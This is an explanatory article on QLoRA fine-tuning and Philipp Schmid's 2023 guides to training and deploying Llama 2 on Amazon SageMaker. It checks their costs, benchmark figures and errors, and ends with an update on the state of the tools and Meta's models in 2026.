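Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices, grids of numbers that the model multiplies with its input. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers, and the training program has to keep several more in memory for each one. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning the largest Llama 1 model this way takes more than 780 gigabytes of memory.

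*LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, which freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices beside it. On OpenAI's GPT-3 this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but the memory by only a factor of three, since the frozen weights still take up room. Dettmers and colleagues therefore compressed the frozen weights as well. For a single matrix, the calculation is

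Y = X·W + s·X·L₁·L₂

X is the input and Y is the output. W is the frozen matrix, which the program stores at 4 bits per number and expands to 16 bits each time it uses the matrix. Training changes only L₁ and L₂, which together are called an adapter. The fixed number s sets how much the adapter affects the output.

Suppose W has 5,120 rows and columns, like the attention matrices in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, so it holds 26,214,400 numbers. At a rank of 64, L₁ has 5,120 rows and 64 columns, and L₂ has 64 rows and 5,120 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the adapter's size as the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and outputs. In this example, the adapter has 64 × 10,240, or 655,360 numbers, which is 2.5% of the original matrix. The product of L₁ and L₂ has the same dimensions as W, but it can change the output in at most 64 independent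 directions.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. A trained model's weights cluster around zero in a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues spaced the 16 values to match that curve, with more of them near zero. They compressed the weights in blocks of 64, each with its own scaling factor, and then compressed the scaling factors too. With this compression, they could fine-tune the largest Llama 1 model in less than 48 gigabytes of memory. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1, the compressed model took up about 5 gigabytes and the adapters only 26 megabytes.

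In the QLoRA paper's experiments, the results matched those of ordinary fine-tuning only when every linear layer had an adapter. Adapters on just two kinds of attention matrix, the usual practice at the time, fell short for large models. The rank made no difference. Schmid's guide of 26 July sets the rank to 64 but does not specify which matrices should get adapters, so Hugging Face's PEFT library, which adds them, used its default for Llama models, the same two kinds of attention matrix. The printed recipe therefore probably lost some quality, even though, according to a code comment, its settings follow the QLoRA paper.

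### Training a model for $18

Schmid published *Fine-tune LLaMA 2 (7-70B) on Amazon SageMaker* (2023) on launch day. It shows how to train the 13-billion-parameter base model to follow instructions. The training data is Dolly, a free dataset of 15,011 examples written by employees of the software company Databricks. Each example has an instruction, an answer and sometimes background text.

The code puts the headings "### Instruction", "### Context" and "### Answer" above these parts and adds an end token after each example. Any consistent headings would have worked, but users of the finished model had to prompt it with Schmid's headings instead of Meta's `[INST]` markers.

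Examples vary in length, and padding the short ones would waste computing time. Schmid's code joins all the examples end to end and cuts the result into blocks of 2,048 tokens, carrying any remainder into the next batch. The model learns to predict every token in a block, including the instructions, whereas Meta had calculated the training error for Llama 2-Chat only on the answers.

SageMaker then rents a machine, runs three passes over the data and shuts down. At the end the script adds the trained adapters to the original weights, so that other software can load the result like any ordinary model. This merging step needs enough memory for the uncompressed model. Schmid notes that a smaller machine, the g5.2xlarge, can do the training if the user merges the adapters later. He gives these requirements for blocks of 2,048 tokens:

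| Llama 2 size | SageMaker machine | Processors | Largest batch tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | g5.4xlarge | one A10G | 3 blocks |
| 13 billion | g5.4xlarge | one A10G | 2 blocks |
| 70 billion | p4d.24xlarge | eight A100s | 1 block, possibly more |

Training took 31,728 seconds, or 8.8 hours. At $2.03 an hour that comes to $17.89, so Schmid's figure of about $18 is right. It covers one successful run, not failed attempts or the cost of running the model afterwards. Running the model soon costs more than training it, since $18 pays for about two and a half hours on the four-processor machine that Schmid later recommended for serving a model of this size.

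### Training a model to write instructions

The guide of 26 July, *Extended Guide: Instruction-tune Llama 2*, reverses the inputs and outputs of the same dataset. The model receives an answer and learns to write the instruction that could have produced it. In Schmid's example, the input is an email asking a manager for time off from 1 to 4 August, and the correct output is a one-line instruction to write the boss an email requesting those days.

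This is useful because people have plenty of their own writing but no instructions to go with it. Someone could use the trained model to generate an instruction for each of their old emails, then train another model on the pairs to write in the same style. Schmid also cites research suggesting that about 1,000 good examples can work as well as a much larger set of poor ones.

Schmid trained the 7-billion-parameter base model on a single A10G GPU in 3 hours and 8 minutes, for about $3.70. With Flash Attention, training took 2 hours and 8 minutes and cost about $2.60. Flash Attention reorders the attention calculation so that memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. He published a model for this task on the Hub as *philschmid/llama-2-7b-instruction-generator*.

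Schmid handles Meta's licence loosely in the guide. The code downloads a copy of the model that NousResearch had posted and Schmid labels "non-gated", and it includes Meta's own version only as an inactive alternative. A reader who ran the code as printed could get the weights without seeing Meta's terms. Schmid also does not mention the licence's limit on training other models with Llama 2's output, even though the whole purpose of the guide was to generate training data.

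Xu Haoran translated this guide into Chinese for Hugging Face's account on SegmentFault, a site for programmers, with a credit and a link to Schmid. *Preparing Data for Fine-tunings of Large Language Models*, a tutorial on heidloff.net, names the guide and borrows its prompt and code. In the tutorial, the trained model receives the names of four Twitter founders and generates an instruction to extract them from a passage as a comma-separated list.

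*Instruction-Tune Llama2 with TRL* (Sawant, 2024) reproduces almost all of Schmid's text under Sawant's name, with newer software versions. It also repeats Schmid's mistake of giving the QLoRA paper the title "Quantization-aware Low-Rank Adapter Tuning for Language Generation", when the real one is "Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs". This shared error is much better evidence of copying than a matching prompt template.

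### Safety in the training guides

Neither guide contains safety advice. On 18 July Schmid told readers to accept Meta's licence, but the later guide omits even that instruction. Both start from base models, which had none of Llama 2-Chat's safety tuning. The Dolly categories Schmid lists are ordinary tasks such as brainstorming, summarizing and answering questions, and none involves declining a dangerous request.

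This hardly matters for a model that only guesses the instruction behind an email. It matters more for the 18 July guide, which shows readers how to make a general assistant and then points them to instructions for deploying it. The ten-minute guide could easily have included a sentence repeating Meta's warning about deploying base models.

### Running the models on Amazon's cloud

On launch day, SageMaker users could train the 70-billion-parameter model but had no ready-made way to serve it. Hugging Face supplied a container that packaged TGI with everything it needed to run, but the container did not yet support grouped-query attention, which only the largest released model used. Schmid said a new version was on its way.

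By 7 August, when Schmid published his deployment guide, version 0.9.3 could run all three sizes. He recommended one A10G for the 7-billion-parameter model, four for the 13-billion model and eight A100s for the 70-billion model. Eight A10Gs could hold the largest model in compressed form, but he advised against this because long answers might exceed SageMaker's 60-second request limit.

In this guide's text, Schmid describes deploying the 13-billion-parameter chat model on four A10Gs, but the code deploys the 70-billion-parameter model on eight A100s. At the prices Hugging Face listed the following month, the machine in the text cost $7.09 an hour and the one in the code cost $37.69. A reader who copied the code would have paid more than five times the expected hourly rate until they ran the commands at the end that delete the server.

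Hugging Face measured speeds and costs more systematically in September, in *Llama 2 on Amazon SageMaker a Benchmark*, which Schmid also posted on his site. It covers 60 combinations of model, machine and number of simultaneous requests. Some of the tests used GPTQ, a method that compresses a finished model to 4 bits per weight. The main results were:

| Model | Machine | Requests at once | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
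|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, compressed | g5.2xlarge | 5 | 120 | $3.50 |
| 13 billion, compressed | g5.2xlarge | 5 | 72 | $5.87 |
| 70 billion, compressed | g5.12xlarge | 5 | 33 | $59.08 |
| 7 billion | g5.12xlarge | 20 | 450 | $4.38 |
| 13 billion | g5.12xlarge | 20 | 296 | $6.66 (recalculated) |
| 70 billion | p4d.24xlarge | 20 | 322 | $32.56 (recalculated) |
| 7 billion | g5.12xlarge | 1 | 61 | $32.05 |
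| 13 billion | g5.12xlarge | 1 | 47 | $41.76 |
| 70 billion | p4d.24xlarge | 1 | 25 | $427.05 |

The benchmark lists $2.21 and $10.43 for the two recalculated costs, about a third of what its own speeds and hourly prices imply. At those figures, the 13-billion-parameter model would cost half as much to run as the 7-billion one on the same machine, which is implausible. The benchmark's conclusion repeats the $2.21, so a company that budgeted from that figure would have set aside far too little.

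Compression let the 13-billion-parameter model run on one A10G instead of four. The number of simultaneous requests affected cost even more. A million tokens from the 70-billion model cost $427 when the machine handled one request at a time and about $33 when it handled 20, because the hourly price was the same either way. All these costs are for a machine in constant use, and a company with occasional visitors would have paid more per token.

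Schmid next turned to Inferentia2, a processor that Amazon designed for running models. Models must be converted to run on this chip, and the conversion fixes the text length and the number of simultaneous requests. Converting the 7-billion-parameter chat model took about an hour and 120 gigabytes of memory, so Schmid supplied a converted copy for *Deploy Llama 2 7B on AWS inferentia2 with Amazon SageMaker* (2023). The copy accepted 2,048 tokens, half of Llama 2's usual limit.

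In March 2024 he did the same for the largest chat model, this time at the full 4,096 tokens, in *Deploy Llama 2 70B on AWS Inferentia2 with Hugging Face Optimum* (2024). The server produced 42.23 tokens per second at $12.98 an hour, compared with about 38.5 at $16.28 on eight A10Gs. Schmid calculates a 44.7% improvement in price per token, but by his figures the price is about 27% lower. He acknowledges that the comparison is rough because the A10G test used shorter texts.

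These guides also show the move to chat templates. In August 2023 Schmid wrote his own function to assemble Meta's markers. By November he was using a chat template, and in March he called preparing the prompt manually "error prone". His March code still converts the formatted prompt to text before sending it to the server, which can leave two start tokens at the beginning.

### What still works in 2026

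Meta released Llama 3 about three weeks after the March guide, and by 23 May Schmid had redone it as *Deploy Llama 3 70B on AWS Inferentia2 with Hugging Face Optimum* (2024). The models he recommended quickly became outdated, but the training method, QLoRA, has lasted. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) uses it with Hugging Face's transformers and PEFT libraries to adapt a model to describe what proteins do. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) also uses QLoRA.

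The code has aged less well. Schmid's installation commands pin exact library versions from the summer of 2023. Sawant's January 2024 copy already uses newer versions and turns on Flash Attention with a built-in option, where the earlier code needed a separate patch. Anyone who installs current versions will probably have to rewrite more than Sawant did.

The deployment guides depend on TGI, which Hugging Face has stopped developing. Hugging Face's *Text Generation Inference* documentation limits further work to minor fixes and recommends other server programs, vLLM and SGLang. According to Spheron's *Migrate from Hugging Face TGI to vLLM or SGLang on GPU Cloud* (2026), Hugging Face announced the change in December 2025 and closed the code to further edits on 21 March 2026. The container in Schmid's guides may still serve Llama 2, but it is a poor starting point for a new project.

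Meta has discontinued Llama 2. Copies remain in circulation, including TheBloke's *Llama 2 7B*, whose page on the Hub has instructions for current software. The Llama family ended with Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. A year later Meta introduced a replacement, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) calls it "a clean break" from Llama. *Life After Llama* reports that the decision worried developers who had built projects on Llama's open weights. Meta also closed its Llama API, an online service for developers, on 6 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Meta 将于明日下线 Llama API 公共预览版* (2026) ("Meta to take the Llama API public preview offline tomorrow").

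Meta's short closed period ended in August 2026, when it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer and promised to open a more powerful model, as described in Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). That model followed on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety training because of the risks of open weights. The licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, so Meta has again attached conditions to an open release. Meta limits the claim in the title to US models, since the best open-weight models now come from China.

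Developers can fine-tune Muse Spark Open with TorchTitan, a training library described in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Schmid's $18 recipe would not work for a model this large. The model's 816 billion parameters take up 408 gigabytes at 4 bits each, before training begins, and the A10G he rented in 2023 has only 24 gigabytes of memory.
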